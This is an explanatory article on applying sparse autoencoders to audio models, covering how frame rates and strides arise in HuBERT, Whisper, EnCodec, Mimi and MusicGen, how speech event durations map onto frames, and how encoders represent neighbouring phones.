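# Frame rates, event durations and always-present attributes in the sparse analysis of audio models

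## Audio frames and per-frame sparse autoencoders

Neural networks that transcribe speech, compress recordings or generate music usually start by converting the sound wave into a sequence of vectors, each of which represents a short stretch of time. Later layers keep this sequence form. Each step of the sequence is called a frame, and the number of frames per second is the frame rate. Most current audio models have frame rates between about 12 and 75 hertz (Hz), so consecutive frames are about 13 to 80 milliseconds apart. An activation is the vector that a model computes for one frame at one layer.

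Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool borrowed from work on text models, to find out what activations represent. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Ideally, each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a vowel, laughter or a male voice. The usual SAE decodes each frame independently, but the properties it should find can last from a few frames to the whole recording. How an SAE handles short, long and constant properties depends on how frames are produced and on what its training rewards.

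### From waveform to frames

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, and speech models usually use 16,000 samples per second of audio. A convolutional layer slides a short window along the list and computes one output vector at each position. The distance between consecutive positions is the layer's stride, so a layer with stride 2 halves the length of the sequence. When layers are stacked, their strides multiply.

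*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) is a speech encoder that learns without transcripts by predicting cluster labels for masked stretches of audio. Its seven convolutional layers have strides of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, so it produces one frame for every 320 audio samples. At 16,000 samples per second, that is 50 frames per second, or one every 20 milliseconds.

The amount of sound in each frame depends on the layers' strides and their window widths, which are 10, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. The first layer covers 10 samples, and each later layer adds its width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers beneath it. The total is 10 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 80 + 160 = 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds. Because frames are 20 milliseconds apart, neighbouring frames share 5 milliseconds of sound. *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), which describes the speech encoder whose design HuBERT follows, gives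 the same 25 milliseconds but an output rate of 49 Hz, because one second of audio has room for only 49 complete windows at this spacing. Frames are limited to 25 milliseconds of sound only at the input to the transformer, the main body of the network, whose attention layers let each frame draw on the rest of the recording.

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, also uses 50 frames per second but computes them differently. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) start from a spectrogram, which records the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands. They compute it on 25-millisecond windows that begin every 10 milliseconds, which gives 100 columns per second. Two convolutional layers of width 3 follow, and the second has a stride of 2, which halves the rate and leaves 1,500 frames for each 30-second segment that Whisper processes.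 Each frame draws on five columns of the spectrogram and so covers 25 + 4 × 10 = 65 milliseconds, as Cho, Choi and Kim (2026) calculate in *Stride-k Subsampling*. Because frames are spaced 20 milliseconds apart, two neighbours share 45 of their 65 milliseconds.

Cho and his co-authors also tested how much of this overlap Whisper can do without, by discarding frames just before the transformer. When they kept every second frame, the word error rate of the largest Whisper on clean read speech rose only from 4.31 to 4.63 per cent. When they kept every third, it rose to 16.20 per cent, although windows of 65 milliseconds spaced 60 milliseconds apart still cover the whole recording. For the smallest Whisper, keeping every second frame raised the error rate from 8.86 to 21.23 per cent, so the claim that half the frames are dispensable holds for the largest model but not for every Whisper model.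 The remaining frames are also renumbered consecutively, so the transformer receives speech that is in effect two or three times too fast. The experiment does not separate the harm this does from the harm of the lost sound.

Codecs, networks that compress sound into a sequence of codes and rebuild the waveform from them, produce frames in much the same way. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) presents EnCodec, which has strides of 2, 4, 5 and 8. Their product is again 320, but the input has 24,000 samples per second, so EnCodec produces 75 frames per second. It then replaces each frame's vector with a sum of entries from up to 32 learned lists called codebooks, and the decoder receives this sum. The first codebook supplies the entry nearest to the vector, and each later codebook supplies the entry nearest to the error that remains.

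Mimi, the codec of the spoken-dialogue model Moshi, compresses time much further. It has strides of 4, 5, 6 and 8 and a final layer of stride 2, which multiply to 1,920 and leave 12.5 frames per second (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024, *Moshi*). Each frame carries eight 11-bit codes from codebooks of 2,048 entries. The bitrate is therefore 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits per second, which matches the 1.1 kilobits per second given in Kyutai's *Model Card for Mimi*. The frame rate of the speech generator CosyVoice 3 falls in between. Its language model generates 25 speech tokens per second, one code each, and further networks turn the tokens into sound (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *CosyVoice 3*).

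| Model | Input samples per second | Samples per frame | Frames per second | Spacing | Codes per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 16,000 | 320 | 50 | 20 ms | none, continuous vectors |
| Whisper encoder | 16,000 | 320 | 50 | 20 ms | none, continuous vectors |
| EnCodec, 24 kHz version | 24,000 | 320 | 75 | 13.3 ms | up to 32 |
| EnCodec, 48 kHz version | 48,000 | 320 | 150 | 6.7 ms | up to 16 |
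| Mimi | 24,000 | 1,920 | 12.5 | 80 ms | 8 |
| CosyVoice 3 speech tokens | – | – | 25 | 40 ms | 1 |
| MusicGen | 32,000 | 640 | 50 | 20 ms | 4 |

Some music generators don't use codes. DiffRhythm, a diffusion-type model, starts from noise and refines a whole sequence of continuous frame vectors step by step. A decoder then turns the vectors into a waveform. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) train SAEs on vectors of this kind and on EnCodec's.

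A frame-based analysis cannot locate a sound in time more precisely than the spacing between frames. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) apply SAEs to the language model inside CosyVoice 3 in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*. They list among their limitations that they cannot place the onset of a sound more finely than 40 milliseconds.

### MusicGen's staggered codebooks

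In MusicGen, a single step of the model can hold codes from several frames of music. MusicGen is a transformer that generates music by predicting EnCodec-style codes, four for every frame. Predicting them one after another would take 200 steps per second of music. Predicting all four at once would take 50, but would ignore how the codes within a frame depend on one another. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) uses a compromise called the delay pattern, which shifts each codebook one step later than the one before it. Step *s* of the sequence therefore holds the code from codebook *k* that belongs to frame *s* − *k* + 1.

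Step 10, for example, contains the first code of frame 10, the second code of frame 9, the third of frame 8 and the fourth of frame 7. MusicGen looks up a learned vector for each code and adds the four vectors, and the sum enters the transformer as a single step. The steps are still 20 milliseconds apart, but each one mixes codes from four frames, spanning 80 milliseconds, before any attention layer acts. The transformer must then predict step 11, including the first code of frame 11, when it has only one of the four codes of frame 10. *Stack-and-Delay* (2023) describes this as decoding with partial knowledge of the preceding time step.

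SAE activity at step 10 in MusicGen therefore does not necessarily concern frame 10. It may reflect the coarse code of that frame, the fine detail of frame 7, or the prediction of frame 11. The difference matters for a drum hit but hardly for a chord that lasts a second. The Moshi dialogue model has a milder form of the problem, since it delays the acoustic codes by one or two steps relative to the first, more phonetic code, and each step lasts 80 milliseconds.

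### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Let *x* be an activation with *d* entries. The encoder of the SAE turns it into a longer vector *z* with *m* entries, and the decoder tries to recover *x* from *z*:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, w_i .$$

Here σ is a simple function that sets many entries to zero, and *w*ᵢ is the *i*-th column of the decoder matrix, a direction in the space of activations. A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its own direction *w*ᵢ and a strength *z*ᵢ that varies from frame to frame. The dictionary is the full set of directions, and it usually has several times as many directions as the activation has entries. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,144 latents, eight times the 768 entries in the activations of HuBERT-base and Whisper-small.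 The vector *b*_dec is the same for every frame of every recording, so it can represent what the whole corpus has in common but nothing specific to one speaker or room.

Training adjusts the matrices and the two bias vectors so as to make the squared error small:

$$\ell_{\text{rec}}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

With more latents than dimensions, an SAE could reproduce every activation perfectly by using hundreds of latents at a time, and none of them would have to be interpretable on its own. An SAE therefore needs a rule that keeps *z* sparse, and audio researchers have used three.

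The oldest of these adds a penalty on the total strength of the latents, known as the L1 norm:

$$\ell(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

Here σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Paek and his co-authors try values of λ from 0.005 to 0.15. The formula does not set the number of active latents, which can be measured only after training. The penalty also grows in proportion to each latent's activation, so it discourages strong activations even where they are accurate.

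TopK directly controls the number of nonzero values. The encoder computes all *m* values, keeps the *k* largest (*k* is the sparsity budget) and sets the others to zero, so the squared error alone can serve as the loss. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025) uses budgets of 32 and 100 on MusicGen. For codecs, *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets *k* to a tenth of the size of the frame vector, which comes to 13 for EnCodec and 52 for Mimi.

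BatchTopK applies the budget to a batch of frames instead of to each frame. From a batch of *B* frames it keeps the *B* × *k* largest values. Suppose that *k* is 2 and the batch consists of a quiet frame with latent values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and a loud one with values 3, 2 and 1.5. TopK would keep two values in each. BatchTopK keeps 3, 2, 1.5 and 0.9, so the loud frame gets three latents and the quiet one gets one. Frames still average *k* latents each, but a frame in a pause can use fewer so that other frames can use more. Aparin and colleagues compared BatchTopK with two other activation functions, TopK and JumpReLU, and found it slightly better on both reconstruction and sparsity. They chose a budget of 50, and Koriagin and colleagues use the same budget with a dictionary size of 16,384.

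The superposition hypothesis is the reason to expect sparse directions to be meaningful. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting these directions overlap. If only a few properties are present in any one input, a method that must rebuild each activation from a few directions should do best by finding the directions the network uses. Training may not find them, however, because neither the squared error nor any of the sparsity rules directly rewards meaning.

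All work with these tools uses the density of a latent, which is the share of frames in a corpus on which the latent is active. Since *k* latents are active per frame on average, the mean density over a dictionary of *m* latents is *k*/*m*. This is 50/6,144, or 0.8 per cent, for the dictionary of Aparin and colleagues, 0.3 per cent for that of Koriagin and colleagues, and about 1 per cent for the codec dictionaries of Wang and colleagues. The densities of individual latents range from far below the mean to far above it.

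### Frames without order

Researchers developed SAEs of this kind on text. A text token is a word or part of one, drawn from a fixed list, and a person who sees the tokens on which a latent is active can often guess what they have in common. This is harder with audio frames. Singh and colleagues point out that 20 milliseconds of music is almost imperceptible, and Hsu and colleagues name the varying length and unmarked boundaries of speech units as a basic difficulty. *Moshi* estimates that English speech amounts to about 3 to 4 text tokens per second, compared with 25 speech tokens in CosyVoice 3 and 50 frames in Whisper. Because the sparsity budget applies per step, an SAE with *k* = 50 has 150 to 200 active latents for a second of speech as text, 1,250 in CosyVoice 3 and 2,500 in Whisper. The larger total does not make each step easier to describe. CosyVoice 3 has text and speech tokens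 in one sequence, and at layer 20 of its language model, the fraction of variance explained by Koriagin and colleagues' SAE is 0.08 lower at the speech tokens than at the text tokens.

A sentence shuffled word by word is still a list of recognisable words. Shuffled audio frames are noise to a listener, but to the training of an SAE they are as good as the original. For a corpus of *N* frames, training minimises

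$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell(x_t),$$

where each term contains a single frame. The value of a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so one could cut every recording into frames, mix them all together and obtain the same *L* for any given dictionary. In practice researchers do just that. Aparin and colleagues store the activations in buffers and shuffle them before training, and Wang and colleagues say outright that they treat each frame independently. BatchTopK weakens the separation a little, because the frames of a batch compete for one budget. But the outcome of that competition depends on which frames share the batch and not on how they follow one another.

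In a 30-second recording, which Whisper turns into 1,500 frames, one latent might be active for 50 frames in a row (one second), as a latent for a held note might be, while another is active in 50 frames scattered across the recording. Both have a density of 3.3 per cent within the recording and take up 50 places in the budget, and if their activations are equally strong, they incur the same L1 penalty. If they also reduce the squared error by the same amount, the loss does not favour either one. The activation vectors may still carry information about time, because the model under study has mixed context into them and neighbouring frames overlap. When a latent stays active over a long run, it does so because neighbouring activations are similar. SAE training adds no pressure towards long runs unless a researcher includes a loss term that ties successive frames together.

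## How many frames a sound occupies, and how context spreads it over more

Neighbouring activations can stay similar for as long as the underlying sound lasts, and sounds vary widely in length. The release of a [b] takes less than a hundredth of a second, while a voice lasts as long as the recording. The number of frames an event fills is its duration in seconds multiplied by the frame rate.

### Durations in speech and music

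Stop consonants such as [b] and [t] contain some of the shortest events in speech. The speaker blocks the airflow and releases it with a burst, and after a short delay the vocal folds start to vibrate. Chodroff and Wilson (2017), in *Structure in talker-specific phonetic realization*, measured the time from release to vibration in 88,725 stops that 180 Americans produced while reading sentences aloud. It averaged 8 milliseconds for [b], 14 for [d] and 17 for [g], and 51 for [p], 56 for [k] and 61 for [t]. When 24 other speakers read single syllables in a fixed carrier sentence, [t] averaged 98 milliseconds, so the shorter figures apply to connected reading, not careful speech.

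Some letters that spell a stop are pronounced without a burst. *Production of English Stops by Mandarin Chinese Learners* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) examined American recordings from TIMIT, a corpus in which all 630 speakers read the same two sentences. The [t] of "water" was a flap, a quick tap of the tongue, in 46 of 50 recordings, and the speaker did not release the final [d] of "had" in 31 of 50. A latent that responds to bursts will therefore miss many of the *t*s and *d*s in a transcript.

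A phone is one speech sound as spoken, such as the [s] in "suit". In *Probing the phon*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026) found a mean phone duration of 81.6 milliseconds in one of the two shared TIMIT sentences and 73.9 in the other. The medians were 80 and 60 milliseconds, and the standard deviations were about 48, so phones of 30 or 130 milliseconds are common. In *A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024) give a similar mean of 84 milliseconds for audiobooks.

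*Multi-parametric analysis of speech timing in inter-talker identical twin pairs* cites earlier studies in which speakers averaged 4 to 5 syllables per second with pauses included and 5 to 6 without. At the rate without pauses, a syllable lasts 170 to 200 milliseconds. *Language-independent talker-specificity in first-language and second-language speech production by bilingual talkers* lists both rates for several groups of speakers, and their ratio shows how much of a recording is silence. Silence made up about 20 per cent of the recording when the Korean group read a passage, and about 45 per cent in one sample of the Russian group's spontaneous speech.

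A pitch accent is a movement of the voice's pitch that makes a stressed syllable stand out. The available figures are for the spacing of accents, not their length. *Language specificity in cortical tracking of speech rhythm* reports that stress feet, the groups formed by a stressed syllable and the unstressed ones after it, recur about 2 to 2.5 times per second. Since not every stressed syllable carries an accent, accents are on average at least 400 to 500 milliseconds apart. The dominant rhythm of music is similarly slow, at about 2 Hz, compared with about 4.5 Hz for speech, according to *Auditory-motor synchronization and perception suggest partially distinct time scales*. Half a second is therefore a reasonable round figure for a note on the beat, though ornaments are much shorter and held notes much longer. In the parallel recordings of *NHSS* (2020), sung utterances last longer than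 spoken ones, and the durations of sung words vary more.

Phrases are harder to delimit. *A universal of speech timing* (Inbar, Grossman and Landau, 2025) studied intonation units, stretches of speech that share one pitch contour, in 48 languages and found that their rate peaks at 0.6 Hz, or one every 1.67 seconds. A Language Log post about the study, *Intonation units form low-frequency rhythms*, expresses doubt that speech has a single well-defined series of such units, because linguists usually treat phrases as nested inside one another. It is therefore safer to treat 1.67 seconds as an order of magnitude than as the length of a well-defined unit. The length of a whole utterance depends on how the makers of a corpus divided the recordings. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2025) reports mean utterance lengths of 7.4 seconds for a test portion of LibriSpeech,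 a corpus of audiobooks, and 12.3 seconds for the portion on which HuBERT was trained.

| Event | Duration or spacing | 12.5 Hz | 25 Hz | 50 Hz | 75 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of [b] | 8 ms | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Release of [t] | 61 ms | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Phone | 80 ms | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Syllable | 200 ms | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Stress foot (closest average spacing of pitch accents) | 400–500 ms | 5–6 | 10–12.5 | 20–25 | 30–37.5 |
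| Note on the beat | 500 ms | 6 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Intonation unit | 1.67 s | 21 | 42 | 83 | 125 |
| Utterance, LibriSpeech test portion | 7.4 s | 93 | 185 | 370 | 555 |
| Utterance, LibriSpeech training portion | 12.3 s | 154 | 308 | 615 | 923 |

### Ten seconds at 50 Hz

Suppose a ten-second recording of one person contains two seconds of pauses and eight seconds of speech at five syllables per second. A 50 Hz model turns the recording into 500 frames, of which 100 are silent. The other 400 contain 40 syllables of 10 frames each, or about 100 phones of 4 frames each. The speech has about six intonation units and at most 20 to 25 pitch accents. The release of a [t] lasts 3 frames, and the release of a [b] lasts less than half a frame. The speaker's voice affects all 400 frames of speech, and the microphone and the room affect all 500 frames.

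With a sparsity budget of 50, an SAE can have 25,000 activations across the 500 frames of this recording. A latent for the room would account for 500 of them, one per frame. A latent for [s] would account for only 25 if the speaker says five [s] sounds of 100 milliseconds each. A latent's duty cycle is the share of a recording's frames on which it is active, so it is 100 per cent for the room and 5 per cent for [s]. Doubling the frame rate would double both counts and leave the duty cycles unchanged.

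That holds only while events are long compared with the spacing of frames. An event rarely begins exactly where a frame begins. If it lasts *d* milliseconds and frames are *s* milliseconds apart, an average of *d*/*s* frame boundaries fall inside it, so it touches 1 + *d*/*s* frames. A latent that is active whenever a frame contains any part of the event will have a duty cycle of

$$\frac{n\,(d+s)}{T}$$

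for *n* well-separated events in a recording of length *T*. For five events in ten seconds, the results are as follows.

| Event | Share of the time | 12.5 Hz | 25 Hz | 50 Hz | 75 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of [b], 8 ms | 0.4% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| [s], 100 ms | 5% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 5.7% |

At 12.5 Hz, a latent that responds to the release of a [b] can appear active for eleven times as long as the release lasts. Its active time also comes within a factor of about two of that for [s], although [s] lasts more than twelve times as long as the release. Comparing duty cycles between a codec at 12.5 Hz and an encoder at 50 Hz is therefore unreliable for brief sounds, even if both dictionaries contain the same latent.

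### Shared frames at low rates

The same reasoning gives the number of phones per frame. If phones follow one another without gaps and last *m* milliseconds on average, a stretch of *s* milliseconds contains parts of 1 + *s*/*m* phones on average. The mean phone length in TIMIT is 81.6 milliseconds, which gives 1.2 phones per frame at 75 Hz, 1.25 at 50 Hz, 1.5 at 25 Hz and 2 at 12.5 Hz. The number also depends on how much sound each frame draws on, which can be more than the frame spacing. The 65 milliseconds that enter each Whisper frame before the transformer contain parts of 1.8 phones.

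Saloev and his co-authors studied this crowding in Mimi, the 12.5 Hz codec. They took the two shared TIMIT sentences and kept only the recordings of the most common length for each. This left 58 speakers with 42 frames for "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", and 55 with 35 frames for the other. They labelled each frame with the phone that fills most of its 80 milliseconds and compared the labels with Mimi's first code. The code nearly determined the phone, since the most frequent phone for a code accounted for 89 per cent of its occurrences on average. Each phone, however, was spread over the equivalent of about six equally likely codes.

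Those codes also changed with the sentence. Saloev and colleagues measured how much each phone's distribution of codes differed between the two sentences, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. The average was 0.61, compared with 0.14 when they shuffled occurrences between the sentences, and the difference was significant for 14 of the 15 shared phones. For [s], the two sets of codes hardly overlapped. Mimi's first code seems to represent a phone together with its surroundings, as expected when a typical frame contains parts of two phones.

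The 89 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone read the same words in the same number of frames. A code tied to one place in the sentence is therefore also tied to the phone at that place. The study's baseline, which shuffles codes at random, does not remove this confound. How the codes change between sentences is more informative, although two sentences offer few contexts per phone.

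An SAE can represent a frame that straddles two phones with one latent for each phone. A single code is one choice from a list, so keeping [s] before [u] distinct from [s] before [i] requires a separate entry for each. Training can find the two-latent solution only if the encoder has mapped the mixed frame to something close to the sum of the two phone vectors. If the mixture has its own direction, a latent for the mixture uses one of the active latents allowed per frame, while two phone latents would use two.

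### Repeated frames at high rates

A longer sound produces many frames that differ little. A syllable of 200 milliseconds fills 15 frames at 75 Hz, and the steady part of its vowel may fill half of them. Cho, Choi and Kim's experiment on Whisper also suggests that neighbouring frames are similar, since removing every second frame raised the largest model's error rate only slightly.

An SAE's training loss is a sum over frames, so a 200-millisecond vowel counts 25 times as much as an 8-millisecond release if their errors are the same size. A direction that slightly improves the reconstruction of long vowels can therefore lower the loss more than one that reconstructs every [b] release exactly. The number of frames in a training set also overstates its variety, because sounds are repeated across frames. A million frames at 50 Hz amount to five and a half hours of audio and, at four frames per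 phone, at most 250,000 phones.

The examples people use to name a latent have the same redundancy. Koriagin and colleagues collect the 20 positions where a latent is most active and write a label from the five strongest. For speech, they play a one-second clip around each of the five. A syllable fills five positions at 25 Hz, so all five clips could come from a single syllable unless the selection takes only one position from each recording. Each clip also contains about twelve phones, and the listener has to work out which of them the latent responds to.

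### Density as a product of two factors

The density of a latent combines two quantities. Let recording *u* have *T*ᵤ frames, with the latent active on *a*ᵤ of them, and let *P* be the set of recordings in which it is active at least once. The density is then

$$\frac{\sum_{u} a_u}{\sum_{u} T_u} \;=\; \frac{\sum_{u \in P} T_u}{\sum_{u} T_u} \;\times\; \frac{\sum_{u \in P} a_u}{\sum_{u \in P} T_u}.$$

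If all recordings are equally long, the first factor is the share of recordings that contain the property, and the second is the average duty cycle within those recordings.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 ten-second utterances at a frame rate of 50 Hz. Every utterance contains [s] sounds, which fill 5 per cent of its frames. One utterance in twenty has a very deep voice, which for simplicity counts as present in every frame, including pauses.

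| Property | Utterances that contain it | Frames in each of them | Total frames | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [s] | 1,000 of 1,000 | 25 of 500 | 25,000 | 5% |
| Deep voice | 50 of 1,000 | 500 of 500 | 25,000 | 5% |

The two latents have the same density but opposite time structures. A researcher who sorts latents by density, or discards those above a threshold, will treat them alike. SAE training also treats them alike, because it uses shuffled frames. Their density of 5 per cent is high, about six times the mean for the dictionary of 6,144 latents that Aparin and his co-authors trained on speech encoders.

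Cutting the recordings into shorter pieces distinguishes the two properties. Suppose that each utterance is cut into ten one-second pieces and that its five [s] sounds fall in five different pieces. The share of pieces with an [s] is now 50 per cent, and the duty cycle within those pieces is 10 per cent. For the deep voice, the factors remain 5 and 100 per cent. Both densities stay the same. The factors therefore depend on clip length for a local event, but not for a property of whole recordings.

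Even the duty cycle does not distinguish one long run of active frames from scattered single frames. Telling them apart requires counting the runs and measuring their lengths.

### How far the context of an activation reaches

All of these counts are based on the assumption that an activation describes only the sound at its own position in time. Attention gives every frame access to distant sound, but a model does not necessarily use it. Meng and her co-authors call the part of a recording that actually influences an activation its effective context, and they measured it in two ways.

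One method Meng and colleagues used was truncation. They chose a frame, removed all the audio outside a window centred on it, ran the model again and compared the new activation with the original. For HuBERT they also trained a linear classifier on each layer to name the phone at each frame, and counted how many more mistakes it made after the cut. With a 2-second window, the phone error rate at every layer was close to the rate for the full recording. The new activations came close to the originals only with a 4-second window. Meng and colleagues conclude that HuBERT's effective context extends about 2 seconds to either side of a frame, in recordings that last 7.8 seconds on average. At 50 Hz that is 100 frames, or about 25 phones, in each direction. The difference between the two windows suggests that the more distant sound affects parts of the activation that aren't needed to name the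 phone.

The other method uses derivatives. Let *h*ₜ be the activation at frame *t* and *x*_τ the input at frame τ. The influence of one on the other is

$$s(t,\tau) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_\tau} \right\rVert_F ,$$

which measures how strongly *h*ₜ responds to a very small change in *x*_τ. Adding up the influences for each time shift σ = τ − *t*, over all frames of a corpus, and scaling the result so that it sums to one over 5 seconds on either side gives a curve *S*(σ). The value 1 − *S*(0) is then the share of influence that comes from frames other than the central one. It is near 0 if only the frame itself matters and near 1 if almost everything comes from elsewhere.

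Meng and her colleagues first applied this to three six-layer transformers of the same design, one trained to track pitch, one to classify phones and one to classify words. In all three, the influence peaked at the frame itself and fell off steeply and about equally in both directions. The pitch model used the least context, the phone model more and the word model the most. This order makes sense because the period of a voice fits into a few hundredths of a second, while a word spans several phones.

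The self-supervised models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM (a speech encoder related to HuBERT) learn from audio without transcripts. In their 12-layer versions, the use of context grew from layer 1 to layer 7 and then levelled off, below the level of the supervised phone model. Layers that used more context generally allowed better classification of phones and words, except for the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0. HuBERT also needed little future audio. With the entire past but only the next 400 milliseconds, the phone error rate was 12.5 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent for the full recording.

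A context of 2 seconds on either side is compatible with a sharp peak at the centre. The derivative method compares single frames, while truncation removes all 200 frames of context together, and their small individual influences can add up to a noticeable change in the activation. For an SAE on HuBERT, an activation probably depends mostly on the nearby sound and to a lesser extent on a few seconds around it.

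Neither method identifies what the context contributes. Liu and her co-authors studied this in a different kind of model, a recurrent network that computes one vector every 10 milliseconds and is trained to predict the next 120 milliseconds of speech. They trained a separate linear classifier to identify a phone at each moment from 800 milliseconds before the phone's start to 800 milliseconds after it. The classifiers beat the baseline for a period of 540 milliseconds, starting 180 milliseconds before the phone began. On a plain spectrogram the period was 230 milliseconds, which is already longer than a phone because speakers start to shape one sound while they are still producing the previous one.

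Information about an 84-millisecond phone was present for more than six times the phone's length, but the network represented it with different patterns as time passed. When Liu and colleagues applied a classifier trained for one moment to other moments, it kept an accuracy of 40 per cent for no more than 100 milliseconds, although classifiers trained for each moment reached that level for over 200. A latent has one fixed direction, so a single latent should be able to detect the phone for only part of this period.

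### Previous, current and next phone in one frame

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, examined how encoders arrange such information within a single frame. They ran the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM on two corpora with hand-marked phone boundaries, TIMIT and VoxAngeles. VoxAngeles consists of single words from 95 languages that the models were not trained on.

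Choi and his co-authors base their tests on analogies between phones. The lips form [b] and the tongue forms [d], but both are voiced, meaning that the vocal folds vibrate. [p] and [t] are their voiceless counterparts. If a model stores voicing and place of articulation as separate vectors and adds them, then [b] − [d] + [t] should be close to [p]. Choi and his co-authors compute this sum from activations and measure its cosine similarity to real examples of [p]. The analogy succeeds if the average similarity lies between two reference values, the similarity of [p] to other phones and that of [p] to [p] in other utterances. The test covers 236 analogies in TIMIT and 468 in VoxAngeles. This criterion is lenient because a sum only slightly more like [p] than an average phone would pass.

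Earlier work had averaged all the frames of a phone before doing this arithmetic (mean pooling). Choi and colleagues compared this with centre pooling, which keeps only the middle frame. The middle frame did as well as the average, and often better, in all three models and both corpora. Vector arithmetic can therefore recover a phone's features from a single frame. The result also fits the expectation that frames within a phone resemble each other, since averaging similar frames would add little.

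The same test works for neighbouring phones. To find out whether the middle frame of a phone carries the voicing of the phone before it, the researchers use the same frame but sort the examples by the preceding phone. In the later layers, analogies succeeded for the current phone and the phone on either side, but the success rate was close to zero for phones two positions away. Choi and his co-authors also picked random frames from the surrounding phones and tested them for the features of the central phone. In WavLM, success was high throughout the central phone, declined across its two neighbours and approached zero beyond them. HuBERT behaved similarly on TIMIT but less clearly on VoxAngeles, and wav2vec 2.0 did poorly on both. With spectrograms, the test succeeded only within the central phone.

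If a model added the same voicing vector for every voiced phone nearby, nobody could tell from the sum which phone was voiced. Choi and colleagues therefore computed a separate vector for each position. The vector for the current phone is the mean activation in the middle of voiced phones minus that in the middle of voiceless ones:

$$v^{0}_{\text{voicing}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid \text{current phone voiced}\,] - \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid \text{current phone voiceless}\,].$$

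For the previous phone, the researchers still took activations from the middle of the current phone, but grouped them by the previous phone. They did this for eight features and for positions from two phones back to two phones ahead, using the final layer of WavLM. Vectors for different positions were nearly orthogonal. Within each position, the features were related in the same way. For example, the vectors for "high" and "low" vowels pointed in opposing directions, while those for "nasal" and "voiced" were positively related. Vectors were shorter for phones farther from the current one, but they were still present two phones away, where the analogy test had failed. In the other models and layers too, vectors for the same position resembled one another more than vectors for different positions did.

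WavLM represents the voicing of a [b] along one direction when the [b] is the current phone and along a nearly orthogonal one when it is the previous phone. This is notable because voicing is the same physical property in both cases, so one might expect the directions to coincide. Near-orthogonality alone would be unremarkable, because two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually almost at right angles.

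The change from one direction to the next happens at the boundary between phones. Choi and his co-authors took five frames on each side of every boundary where a feature changed and compared each frame with the position-specific vectors. The "next phone voiced" vector matched better before the start of a voiced phone, and the "voiced" vector matched better after it. The two curves crossed at the boundary marked by TIMIT's annotators. At the end of the phone, "voiced" likewise gave way to "previous phone voiced". In a plot of the sentence about the dark suit, the similarities stay level within phones and step up or down between them, although some steps are faint. A fixed-width context window would not have produced this alignment with phones. However, the curves are averages over many boundaries, so they do not show that the change is equally exact at each one.

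The encoders' training may explain this, because they learn by filling in masked stretches of speech from the surrounding sound. A stretch of ten frames, about 205 milliseconds, covers two or three phones. To test this explanation, Choi and his colleagues compared the activations of masked frames with those for the intact recording. The similarity increased through all the layers of HuBERT and WavLM, but in wav2vec 2.0 it peaked in the middle layers and then declined, which may be why the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 do worse in the analogy test. They present this as one interpretation and leave a firmer test to future work.

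### Expected effects on a per-frame SAE

Choi and his co-authors did not train an SAE, so what their results imply for one is an inference. For a frame *t* within phone *j*, their picture of WavLM amounts to

$$x_t \approx c + \sum_{f} \left( a_f^{\,j-1}\, v_f^{-1} + a_f^{\,j}\, v_f^{0} + a_f^{\,j+1}\, v_f^{+1} \right) + r_t ,$$

where *c* is a constant vector, *a* is 1 if the phone in question has feature *f* and 0 otherwise, and *r*ₜ is everything else. An SAE also rebuilds activations as sums of directions. Because the three voicing vectors are nearly orthogonal, a latent aligned with one of them contributes almost nothing towards the other two. An SAE that separates features at all may therefore learn three latents: "previous phone voiced", "voiced" and "next phone voiced".

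Suppose a recording starts with "a bus" and each phone lasts four frames. The [b] is the only voiced phone that counts, because Choi and his colleagues compute the voicing vectors from consonants only.

| Latent | Vowel of "a", frames 1–4 | [b], frames 5–8 | Vowel of "bus", frames 9–12 | [s], frames 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next phone voiced | active | – | – | – |
| Voiced | – | active | – | – |
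| Previous phone voiced | – | – | active | – |

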